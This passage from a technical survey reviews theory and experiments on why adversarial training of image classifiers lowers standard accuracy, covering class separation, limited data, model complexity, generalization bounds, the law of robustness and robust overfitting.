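Every distance is more than twice the budget, so an adversary can't move two images from different classes to the same point. Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least $2r$ apart and the budget is at most $r$. The classifier picks the class that contains the possible image nearest to the input. An unmodified image is at least $2r$ from every other class, so if the adversary moves it by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the rest.

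The classes in Tsipras and colleagues' task have no such separation. They overlap because the Gaussian features can take any value under either label and the first feature sometimes disagrees with the label. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off on image benchmarks comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in the data.

This conclusion is stronger than the measurements can support. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem needs the distance to every possible image of a class, which a finite dataset can't establish. A more serious problem is that separation is a weak condition. An $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.212 only means that two images differ by that much in at least one of their 3,072 numbers, and almost any two photographs do, whatever they show. If someone shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, the classes would probably still be separated except for near-duplicates.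 The theorem would then guarantee that an accurate and robust classifier exists for labels that follow no pattern, even though nobody could learn it from a training set. The measurements are evidence against the kind of overlap in the Tsipras task, but they provide almost no information about how hard it is to find a robust classifier.

Yang and colleagues investigated that difficulty by training networks with several methods and measuring their local Lipschitz constants, which are how much a network's outputs can change per unit of change in the input, within the budget. On CIFAR-10, the constant was 426 after ordinary training, 26 after adversarial training, and as low as 13 with TRADES, a method by Zhang and colleagues that penalizes changes in the output within the budget. Croce and colleagues likewise found that RobustBench models with smaller constants had higher robust accuracy. A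 small constant isn't enough for high standard accuracy, though. On Restricted ImageNet, raising the TRADES penalty from 1 to 6 reduced the constant from 2,145 to 201 and standard accuracy from 92.3% to 88.9%.

The other measurement, the generalization gap, bears more directly on the loss of standard accuracy. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of the unmodified training images correctly but only 83.5% of the unmodified test images, a gap of 16 points compared with 6 for the ordinary network. Nearly all of the adversarially trained network's lost standard accuracy was therefore a failure to generalize, as was the 50-point gap between its robust accuracy on training and test images.

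If robust training lowers standard accuracy because it generalizes poorly, methods that improve generalization should reduce the drop. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN with a TRADES penalty of 3, dropout raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% standard accuracy, so a gap of 2.6 points remained. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to plain adversarial training raised standard accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy. These robust accuracies were measured with a ten-step PGD attack, and a stronger attack would probably reduce them.

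### A cost that comes from limited data

In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues report that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified every training image correctly, with and without an attack, so accuracy and robustness didn't conflict on the training set. They then constructed a problem in which the best possible predictor is both accurate and robust, but adversarial training still does worse than standard training on ordinary inputs when data is scarce.

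Each input in this problem is a number, and the target is the nearest whole number plus some noise. Most inputs are exact whole numbers. The adversary can move an input slightly to either side without changing the nearest whole number. A straight line fits the whole numbers perfectly, and a few examples are enough to learn it. A robust predictor has to be flat around each whole number and rise in between, like a staircase.

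With 40 examples, ordinary training found the line, which also worked for whole numbers missing from the training set. Adversarial training fit steps around the numbers in the training set and predicted poorly elsewhere. With 25,000 examples, the training set contained all of these numbers, and adversarial training had lower standard error than ordinary training. The loss function in this problem is convex, so a failure to optimize can't explain the difference. When Raghunathan and colleagues gave every input the same target, so that the robust predictor was a simple flat line, adversarial training helped at every sample size.

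Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) worked out the mechanism for linear regression in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. When many sets of weights fit the training data, their learner picks the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. Suppose the true weights are $(4,0,1)$ and the only training input is $(0,0,1)$. The learner picks $(0,0,1)$, which is off by 4 in the first weight and exact in the others. Adding the input $(1,1,0)$ with its correct target, 4, forces the first two weights to add up to 4. The smallest such solution is $(2,2,1)$, which is off by 2 in each of the first two weights.

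The standard error is the sum of the squared weight errors, each multiplied by the average square of its feature. If both features have an average square of 1, the extra example lowers the error from 16 to 8. If the second feature has an average square of 10 instead, the error rises from 16 to $4+40=44$, even though the example is correctly labelled, because the learner fits it partly by putting weight on a feature that should have none.

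The general result has the same two parts. With $\Sigma$ for the matrix of average products of the features, the change in standard error is

$$L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})-L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}})=v^\top\Sigma v+2w^\top\Sigma v.$$

Here $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$ and $\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}$ are the weights learned without and with the extra data, $v$ is the part of the true weights that the extra data newly determines, and $w$ is the part still undetermined. In the example, $v=(2,2,0)$ and $w=(2,-2,0)$, and the two terms are 44 and $-72$. The first term is never negative. The second is zero once the data determines every weight, so with enough data the extra examples can't increase the error. They also can't increase it if $\Sigma$ is the identity, because the learner then minimizes the same norm that measures the error.

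This analysis suggests a remedy, robust self-training, which several groups had already proposed for improving robustness:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabeled inputs.
3. Train a robust model on both sets, so that it agrees with the ordinary model on typical inputs and gives stable outputs under perturbation.

In the example, the idea is to still fit the extra input exactly but stay close to the ordinary model on typical inputs instead of keeping the weights small. The first weight is then about 3.64, the second about 0.36, and the standard error about 1.5. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabeled data, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the ordinary model, and its robust error equals its standard error.

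They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabeled images, a budget of 8/255 and a 20-step attack.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with the unlabeled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

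Robust self-training recovered more than half of the 7.9 points of standard accuracy lost in adversarial training. But unlabeled images also improve the ordinary model, and robust self-training is still 4.6 points below an ordinary model trained with them. The effect on standard accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. Against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, robust training slightly raised standard accuracy, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

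If limited data causes the loss of standard accuracy, the loss should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues saw this on subsets of CIFAR-10 and expect the loss to vanish with enough images, which is an extrapolation beyond the 50,000 available. Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend, with adversarial training helping on small training sets and hurting on large ones. On MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found a benefit at every size, and they attribute the disagreement to a different initialization that made optimization easier. The harm reported on large MNIST training sets may therefore have come from poor optimization. The theory of Chen and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, since it allows both trends, depending on the perturbation budget and the amount of data.

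Stutz and colleagues add evidence by measuring where adversarial examples lie. Realistic images fill only a thin region, often called the data manifold, in the space of all pixel values. They generated the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, shears, scalings and rotations, so that they would know the manifold exactly. Standard attacks moved images off this manifold almost at right angles, and the realistic image closest to an attacked letter was nearly always the original.

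Stutz and colleagues also ran attacks that changed only the position, shape and angle of the letter, so the result was still a realistic letter. These attacks succeeded less often as the training set grew and test error fell. Training against them improved standard accuracy, especially when there were few training examples. Stutz and colleagues therefore regard these adversarial examples as ordinary generalization errors that an attack has found.

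Correct answers outside the manifold needn't reduce standard accuracy, since no real image lies there. But the network has to learn to ignore many noise patterns as well as learn the task, which is harder. On the letters, adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many training images to match the standard accuracy of ordinary training. This is a modest increase, but the letters are much simpler than photographs, and half of the training images were unmodified, which favours standard accuracy.

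Stutz and colleagues also report that better standard accuracy didn't make ordinarily trained networks less robust. That finding is less convincing, because attacks on some of these networks already succeeded almost every time, so their robustness could hardly have fallen further.

### Simple classifiers and complicated boundaries

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proposed that classifiers can be both accurate and robust but must then be more complex than classifiers that are only accurate. His first example is close to the Bernoulli model of Schmidt and colleagues. Each coordinate equals the label $y=\pm1$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ otherwise, and the simple classifiers are the linear ones.

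A classifier that uses one coordinate is right 51% of the time, and an adversary with a budget of 0.5 can't change its answer. A classifier that adds up 101 coordinates is right about 58% of the time, but the adversary can shift its sum by 50.5, far more than the sum usually amounts to, so its robust accuracy is practically zero. With 10,000 coordinates, standard accuracy is about 98% and robust accuracy is still practically zero. For classifiers that add up some subset of the coordinates, Nakkiran proved that

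$$\text{robust error}+(\text{standard error})^{\gamma}\ge1$$

for a positive constant $\gamma$, so a very low standard error forces a robust error close to 1. Rounding each coordinate before adding removes the trade-off, as it did in the Bernoulli model.

Nakkiran admits that rounding adds little complexity, and his second example requires much more. The input is a string of $n$ random bits $z$ together with the number $\epsilon g(z)$, and the label is $g(z)$, where $g$ is a function that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier can get the label from the extra number. An adversary can erase that number, so a robust classifier has to compute $g(z)$ from the bits. Such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but the argument also works with any function that is too hard for networks of a given size to compute.

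Raghunathan and colleagues dispute this explanation, pointing out that large networks can fit the training set under attack, and can even fit random labels, so they seem expressive enough. However, a network may be able to memorize the surroundings of 50,000 images without being able to represent a rule that is robust on all images. The existence theorem of Yang and colleagues is similarly limited because it doesn't bound the size of the network needed. They did construct networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of their datasets as a proof of concept, so neural networks can represent the necessary functions for at least those images.

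Ordinary training may also produce a simple decision boundary even when the network could represent a more complicated one. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) trained three small networks on a constructed problem with two classes. Their decision boundaries were much simpler than robustness required, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, was far more robust. The paper also distinguishes a complicated boundary from a class of classifiers that is complicated in the statistical sense, so a robust classifier may need a complicated boundary without needing a complicated class.

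The staircase fits both explanations because its robust predictor is more complex and therefore takes more data to learn. Raghunathan and colleagues proved something similar for linear regression, where extra data can greatly raise the standard error only if the true weights have a much larger norm than the ordinary solution. The explanations suggest different remedies. More images won't prevent the drop in standard accuracy if the network is too limited, and making the network larger should do little by itself if it is already large enough.

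### The best possible robust classifier

Two papers from 2026 study optimal classifiers, without the limits of a small network or dataset. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, allow every possible classifier and measure how far the decision boundary of the best robust one can be from that of the Bayes classifier. The Bayes classifier always picks the more probable class, so it has the lowest possible standard error.

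Within any bounded region, this distance is at most a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$, or a constant times $\epsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth enough. An earlier bound by two of the same mathematicians shrank only as $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which is nearly 1 for a CIFAR-10 image at any realistic $\epsilon$. The theorem assumes that the class densities vary continuously and that one class clearly becomes more probable on each side of the boundary. Both classes are therefore almost equally probable close to the boundary, so moving the boundary slightly lowers standard accuracy very little.

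This result supports the view that robustness to small perturbations need not reduce standard accuracy much, but its constants make it hard to apply to images. In the smooth case, the constant typically grows in proportion to the dimension. For images with 3,072 values and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the dimension times the budget is about 96, while pixel values only range from 0 to 1. Unless the remaining factor is very small, the theorem doesn't restrict the decision boundary at all.

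The finite-data version needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-Cd}$ samples, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 that is at least about $10^{6900}$ images. So a proof that a good classifier exists can be correct even though finding the classifier by this method would take far more data than anyone could collect.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, found a loss of standard accuracy that remains even with unlimited data. The paper studies linear transformers, which are a simplified, easier-to-analyse version of the architecture behind current language models. The model receives unmodified labelled examples of a new task as part of its input, then classifies an attacked example without any change to its weights. Kumano proved that adversarial training on many such tasks brings the model's robust error to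 within the order of $1/\sqrt T+1/N$ of the lowest level any classifier could reach, where $T$ is the number of training tasks and $N$ is the number of examples per task. In general, ordinary training doesn't reach this lowest level even with unlimited tasks and examples.

Standard accuracy drops because the classifier that minimizes robust error weights features differently from the one that minimizes standard error. For two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the weights that minimize standard error are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The weights that minimize robust error against an $\ell_2$ adversary are $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $\tau$ grows with the perturbation budget. The $\tau I$ term reduces the weight of features that are reliable only because they have little noise, since a small perturbation can overwhelm them.

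For example, let one feature have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and let another have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Without an adversary, the features are equally informative, and the best classifier uses both to reach 99.8% accuracy. Against an adversary with a budget of about 1.02, that classifier's robust accuracy is almost zero. The best robust classifier relies almost entirely on the first feature and has 97.9% standard accuracy and 84% robust accuracy. More data would not recover the 1.9 percentage points of standard accuracy it loses. At a budget of 0.1, the best robust classifier would lose only about 0.1 percentage points of standard accuracy, which fits the result of Morris and colleagues that the loss is small for small budgets. If all features had the same noise level, the two classifiers would be identical, and robustness would not reduce standard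 accuracy.

The classes here overlap, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, so the existence theorem of Yang and colleagues doesn't apply. Kumano's adversary is weaker than the one in that task, because its perturbation budget must be too small to cancel the whole difference between the class means. Being able to cancel some of the useful features is enough to cause a lasting loss of standard accuracy, even if the adversary can't make the classes indistinguishable.

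Kumano also trained six-layer transformers, with the usual form of attention, on image tasks and tested them on classes absent from training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%, which is within the variation between runs, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. These networks learned from finite data, so the drops in standard accuracy could come from overlapping classes, too few training tasks, or both.

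## What learning theory says about networks trained against an adversary

Most of the proofs so far assume a specially designed data distribution. Other results in learning theory hold for any distribution, or for a broad family. Many are *generalization bounds*, which guarantee, with high probability over the random choice of training set, that a model's error on new examples exceeds its training error by no more than a stated amount. For an adversarially trained network, this excess is the robust generalization gap. If a bound came close to measured gaps, people could use it to choose a network and its training settings.

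### Capacity bounds

If a learner can fit random labels, its success in fitting the real ones is weak evidence that it has found a pattern. *Rademacher complexity* measures this ability. Give each of the $n$ training examples a random sign $\sigma_i=\pm1$, find the function that matches the signs best, and average the quality of the match over many draws:

$$\mathfrak{R}(\mathcal{H})=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(z_i)\Big].$$

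Here $\mathcal{H}$ contains one loss function for every model the learner could produce, and $z_i$ is a labelled example. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every one of these models satisfies

$$\text{test loss}\le\text{training loss}+2\,\mathfrak{R}(\mathcal{H})+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is only 0.018, so the bound is useful if the complexity is small.

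Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, applied this to the worst loss within an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Against a linear classifier, the adversary lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Suppose the learner keeps the Euclidean length of the weights below $W$. The sum of their absolute values can still be as large as $W\sqrt d$, and this is where the dimension comes in. The complexity under attack is at most the ordinary complexity plus

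$$\epsilon W\sqrt{d/n},$$

and it is never below the ordinary complexity or below a constant fraction of this extra term. If the learner limits the sum of absolute weights instead, the factor $\sqrt d$ disappears. For deep networks, Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the complexity that also contains $\epsilon\sqrt{d/n}$, while an earlier upper bound for the ordinary loss depends on the dimension only logarithmically.

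For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the extra term for a linear classifier is about $0.008W$. The ordinary complexity also grows with the number of pixels, because an image with more pixels is a longer vector. If a typical pixel value is 0.5, the ordinary complexity is between about $0.09W$ and $0.12W$, so the attack increases it by less than a tenth. Unless robust training also needs much larger weights, this increase can't explain why the robust gap on CIFAR-10 is about 50 points when an ordinary network's standard gap is about 6.

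Yin and colleagues tested the dimension term by training linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images at three resolutions, with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels. The robust gap grew with resolution, but the attack also became stronger relative to the image. To keep each image's Euclidean length fixed, they replaced every pixel with four pixels of half the value, but they left the budget per pixel unchanged. If they had copied the pixels at full value, a classifier could have divided its weights among the copies and been exactly as robust as before. Their other prediction is easier to apply. Penalizing the sum of absolute weights reduced the robust gap, both for linear classifiers and for a four-layer network trained on the full MNIST training set.

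Since nobody can compute a neural network's worst-case loss exactly, Yin and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer and bounded a *surrogate loss*, which is easier to compute and never smaller than the real one. This gives a valid upper bound on robust test error, but *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that it doesn't bound the robust generalization gap, which is the difference between the worst-case loss on training data and on test data. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) called the bounds of the time vacuous in many settings, meaning they allow any error.

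Chu (2026) points out in *Concave Certificates* that later bounds for deep networks still grow with depth and width. Choosing a network by such a bound would mean picking a small one, although larger networks usually have higher robust accuracy. Chu removes the dependence on depth and width from the difference between the adversarial and ordinary complexities, but the resulting bound has a term that shrinks with the number of examples $n$ as $n^{-1/d}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, $50{,}000^{-1/3072}$ is 0.996, so the whole training set reduces that term by less than half a percent.

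### When the best learner has to leave its class

A different line of theory studies *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct"), where the goal is to find a number of training examples that is enough for every distribution. In ordinary learning, such a number exists exactly when the class of allowed classifiers has a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The learner then only needs to pick whichever classifier in the class has the lowest training error.

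Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that this recipe can fail under attack. Their construction starts with $3m$ positively labeled points that lie too far apart for their perturbation sets to touch. Each classifier in the class labels the whole space positive except for $m$ isolated spots, each inside the perturbation set of a different point. No two classifiers label the same spot negative, so the VC dimension is at most 1.

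Now suppose that only $2m$ of the points ever occur, and that one classifier has no weak spots near any of them. A learner given $m$ examples can choose a classifier that is robust on all of them. But that classifier's weak spots lie near other points, and the examples don't determine which of those will occur. On average, at least half of the weak spots lie near points that do occur, so the expected robust error is at least 25% even though the robust training error is zero. By combining such classes for every $m$, Montasser and colleagues obtained a single class for which no number of examples is enough to guarantee such a learner a low robust error.

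In this example, a majority vote of any three classifiers solves the problem. No two of them fail at the same point, so at least two are right everywhere. The learner is called *improper* because the vote is not a member of the class. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learners can robustly learn every class with finite VC dimension, under every kind of perturbation. Their learner trains robust classifiers on small subsets of the data and combines them by voting.

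Adversarial training normally produces one network of a fixed architecture, so it resembles the kind of learner that can fail. The resemblance doesn't show that adversarial training fails for this reason, since the proof relies on weak spots placed by hand. The guarantee for voting is far too weak for practical use, because the number of examples it requires can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, which is enormous for large networks. Low robust training error may be a poor guide to robust test error, even in a class with a very small VC dimension.

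### Step size, training time and budget

Unlike capacity and PAC bounds, *stability bounds* account for how the learner searches for its weights. They are based on how much replacing one training example would change the final weights. If the weights would hardly change, the model can't depend much on any particular example, so its training and test losses must be close.

Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, analysed several computers that train together and exchange weights. With one computer, $n$ examples, a constant step size $\mu$ and $T$ training steps, their bound on the expected robust gap becomes

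$$2L_w\,\mu T\Big(L_{wx}\,\epsilon+\frac{L_w}{n}\Big).$$

The constant $L_w$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $L_{wx}$ limits how fast its gradient changes with the input. The proof compares two training runs whose data differ in one example. If the loss is convex and there is no adversary, a small gradient step on a shared example can't move the two sets of weights further apart. With an adversary, the step can move them apart because the example may be perturbed differently in each run. Each such step can increase the distance by at most $2\mu L_{wx}\epsilon$.

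The bound gets the direction of several effects right. In logistic regression with ten computers holding ten examples each, the robust gap grew with both the budget $\epsilon$ and the training time, as it did in the image experiments of *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*. The bound also suggests stopping early. The remaining optimization error falls roughly as $1/(\mu T)$ while the bound on the gap rises as $\mu T\epsilon$, so their sum is smallest when $\mu T$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt\epsilon$. Quadrupling the budget would therefore halve the best amount of training.

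The bound's numerical value, however, is of little use for image networks. Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes in batches of 128, at a constant step size of 0.1, gives $\mu T=7{,}820$. Unless the constants are tiny, the bound then exceeds any realistic loss. It also assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have. The term with $\epsilon$ doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. This may well reflect the method of proof and not a real limit, because enough data does remove the gap in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues.

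*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) avoids such slack by computing the course of training exactly, but only for simple models trained on Gaussian data with a fresh example at every step. For adversarial least squares on a single Gaussian class, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best robust weights, whereas a suitable constant rate does for ordinary least squares without noise. A plausible reason is that ordinary gradients vanish at a perfect fit, but the adversary can still cause an error at the best robust weights, so individual steps keep moving the weights away from them. Since training never reuses examples, the model cannot memorize them, so this result concerns the difficulty of optimization and not the robust gap.

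### The law of robustness

The local Lipschitz constants that Yang and colleagues measured cover only small changes to an input. The *Lipschitz constant* $L$ of a whole function $f$ is the smallest number for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. It is the steepest slope of the function anywhere. If a classifier decides by the sign of $f$ and outputs 0.8 on some image, a perturbation of length less than $0.8/L$ can't change the decision.

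Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a model needs to fit noisy data with a small Lipschitz constant. About $n$ parameters are generally enough to fit $n$ labels. A smooth fit in $d$ dimensions takes on the order of $nd$. More generally, a model with $p$ parameters whose training error is clearly below the noise level has, up to constants and logarithms,

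$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. The labels contain noise that no function of the input can predict.
2. The inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, as happens for Gaussian data in many dimensions.
3. The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters aren't astronomically large.

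The proof is a counting argument. By isoperimetry, a smooth function is almost constant on typical inputs, so it is very unlikely to match random positive and negative labels. The probability that one fixed function matches them is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which is the law.

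For a dataset the size of MNIST, with 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, scaled so that a typical input has length 1, a model with 60,000 parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 28, ignoring constant factors. Its output may therefore change from $-1$ to $+1$ between some inputs only 0.07 apart. The minimum Lipschitz constant falls to about 3 with 4.7 million parameters and to 1 with 47 million.

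Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion that they call highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. MNIST images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways, and an effective dimension between 15 and 150 would put $nd$ between about one and ten million. That range is closer to the parameter counts in the experiments than one parameter per example would be.

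For ImageNet, they estimated that good robust models need at least $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, assuming 14 million images and an effective dimension in the thousands. They also cited an estimate that the effective dimension is about 40. With that figure and the 1.3 million images of the usual benchmark, the formula gives about 50 million parameters, fewer than robust ImageNet models already had in 2021. Nobody can use the law to determine how large an ImageNet model should be until it is settled which dimension to use.

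### From smooth fitting to robust test accuracy

The law concerns training error and a function's steepest slope, or Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke describe the link to robust test error as an open problem. One of their constructions fits the training data with about $nd$ parameters and a small Lipschitz constant, but fails on new examples. It places a smooth bump of the right height on every training example and outputs zero elsewhere. In high dimensions, a new example almost always lies outside every bump, so the function outputs zero whatever the correct label is. A large Lipschitz constant does not rule out robustness either, since a function may be steep in a few places and flat around nearly every input that occurs.

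*Does Order Matter* connects the law to the robust gap through a short inequality. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, $\hat R$ the squared error on unmodified training data, and $\epsilon$ the Euclidean budget. Then

$$\text{robust gap}\ge\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\epsilon\big)^2.$$

No model can have a test error below the noise level, but a smooth model that fits the training data also fits it under attack. With $\sigma^2=0.25$ and a perfect fit, the gap is at least 0.24 when $L\epsilon=0.1$, but the inequality does not guarantee a gap when $L\epsilon=0.5$. Smoothness increases the guaranteed gap because it lowers robust training error without changing the minimum test error. This gap comes from fitting noise and would exist without an adversary.

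The paper then derives a minimum Lipschitz constant from the complexity of the robust loss. Over the whole class of functions, this minimum grows as $n^{1/d}$, the same rate that *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) obtained for arbitrary distributions. Among functions with small error, the minimum also depends on the perturbation budget. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, so without isoperimetry the law places almost no restriction on a network.

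von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, adapted the law to classifiers. Multiplying a network's outputs by ten multiplies its Lipschitz constant by ten and changes none of its decisions, so they replaced the constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They proved that a classifier which fits noisy data with about $n$ parameters must have a small average distance, and that a large one again takes on the order of $nd$ parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with networks that fitted at least 99% of the training data, the distance grew with width and followed the same trend as standard test accuracy.

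These experiments support the predicted direction, but they didn't measure robust test accuracy, and average distance to the boundary can be a poor substitute for it. If half the images are 0.1 from the boundary and half are 1.5 away, the average is 0.8, but an adversary with a budget of 0.5 can change the classification of half of them. If all the images are 0.6 away, the average is lower, but the same adversary can't change any. The fully connected networks also had only about 50% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the average distance included misclassified images.

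Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a network of moderate size can fit a training set under attack whenever the classes are well separated, but that low robust test error can require a number of parameters exponential in $d$. This parameter requirement can hold even if a flat boundary separates the classes, which makes standard classification easy.

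The result uses the fact that a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many points whose perturbation sets don't touch. Points on either side of a flat boundary can lie so close to it that their perturbation sets cross it, so a robust boundary has to bend around each set. A network that is robust at all of these points must in effect store a separate decision for each one, whereas a training set contains only $n$ of them. If the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, the required network size is exponential in $k$ instead of $d$.

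This gives some support to Nakkiran's view that robust classifiers must be more complex, and it answers the objection that large networks already fit the training set under attack. But the result concerns the worst case, where the bends in the boundary follow no pattern. Networks with far fewer than $2^{3072}$ parameters reach 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so robust classification of photographs must be much easier than the worst case. We can't tell from the theorem how much of the remaining error a larger network could remove.

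### When fitting the training set does no harm

*Benign overfitting* means that a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new examples. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved that this can happen under attack. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses *attention* to set how much weight each patch gets. In their simplified version, one patch contains a signal that determines the class and has length $\|\mu\|$, and the others contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ per coordinate. The adversary can move every patch by a distance of up to $\tau$.

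If the signal is strong enough for the number of training examples, adversarial training brings the robust training loss close to zero, and the robust test error is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,\frac{(\|\mu\|-\tau)^2}{\sigma_p^2}\Big)$$

for some constant $C$. The adversary in effect shortens the signal by $\tau$. If the exponent is $-20$ without an attack, it is $-5$ when $\tau$ is half the signal length, which limits robust error to 0.7%. At 80% of the signal length the limit is 45%.

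The size of the perturbation budget $\tau$ also changes what the network learns. When $\tau$ is small, attention learns to favour the signal patch, much as in ordinary training. When $\tau$ is larger but still below the signal length, the perturbations cancel the updates to attention, so all patches keep nearly equal weight and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still generalize, but it needs a stronger signal or more data.

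Zhang, Ding and colleagues report that experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet agree with these conditions, but the formal assumptions are very far from those datasets. The dimension of a patch must exceed roughly the fourth power of the number of training examples, which is about $6\times10^{18}$ for 50,000 images, while a patch of 16 × 16 colour pixels has 768 numbers. The model also assumes that labels are free of noise, so the network never has to fit a wrong one. The paper summarizes work by Hao and Zhang (2024), who found that linear regression and a related simplified model of neural networks become less robust when they fit noisy labels, because their Lipschitz constants grow.

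### Examples that a network cannot learn robustly

A correctly labeled example can act like a noisily labeled one if the network can't use the features that justify its label. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked for such examples by training 60 networks of each architecture, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each. They evaluated each network at its peak robust accuracy, before overfitting, and counted the training images that all 60 got wrong.

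| Architecture | Images that all 60 networks got wrong |
|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 |

MobileNet-V2 is the smallest of these networks and WRN-34-10 the largest. If most of these images were mislabelled, larger networks should fail on them too. Lee and Chung therefore call the images *robustly unlearnable* for a given architecture. The name slightly overstates the difficulty, since networks often fit such images under attack if training continues.

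One theory explains how fitting late in adversarial training may lower robust test accuracy. In its model, a small two-layer network receives inputs with one signal patch and several patches of random noise. In most examples the signal is a feature the network can use, but in a few it is one the network is built to ignore. On those few, the only way to lower the training loss is to memorize the noise patches. The loss stays high, so the updates continue, and the memorized noise eventually outweighs the useful feature. Robust test accuracy then falls even on the kind of example the network had learned correctly.

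Lee and Chung developed this theory for *adversarial distillation*, in which a student network learns to match a robust teacher's output probabilities on attacked images. A teacher that can use the missing feature assigns a high probability to one class on the unlearnable examples, and the student can match that only by memorizing noise. If the teacher instead assigns each class a probability of one half, the student can match it without memorizing anything. This explains how a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student.

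In the theory, there are at most on the order of $\log d$ unlearnable examples, where $\log d$ is about 8 for CIFAR-10, but the experiments found thousands. The theory also assumes that the training attack can change only the signal patch. The proof is therefore better evidence that the mechanism is possible than that it causes most robust overfitting in real networks. It does lead to a test to run before training a student. Lee and Chung found that the teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images was a strong indicator of the student's robustness, and they recommend choosing teachers by it.

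## Experiments on which features robust and standard models use

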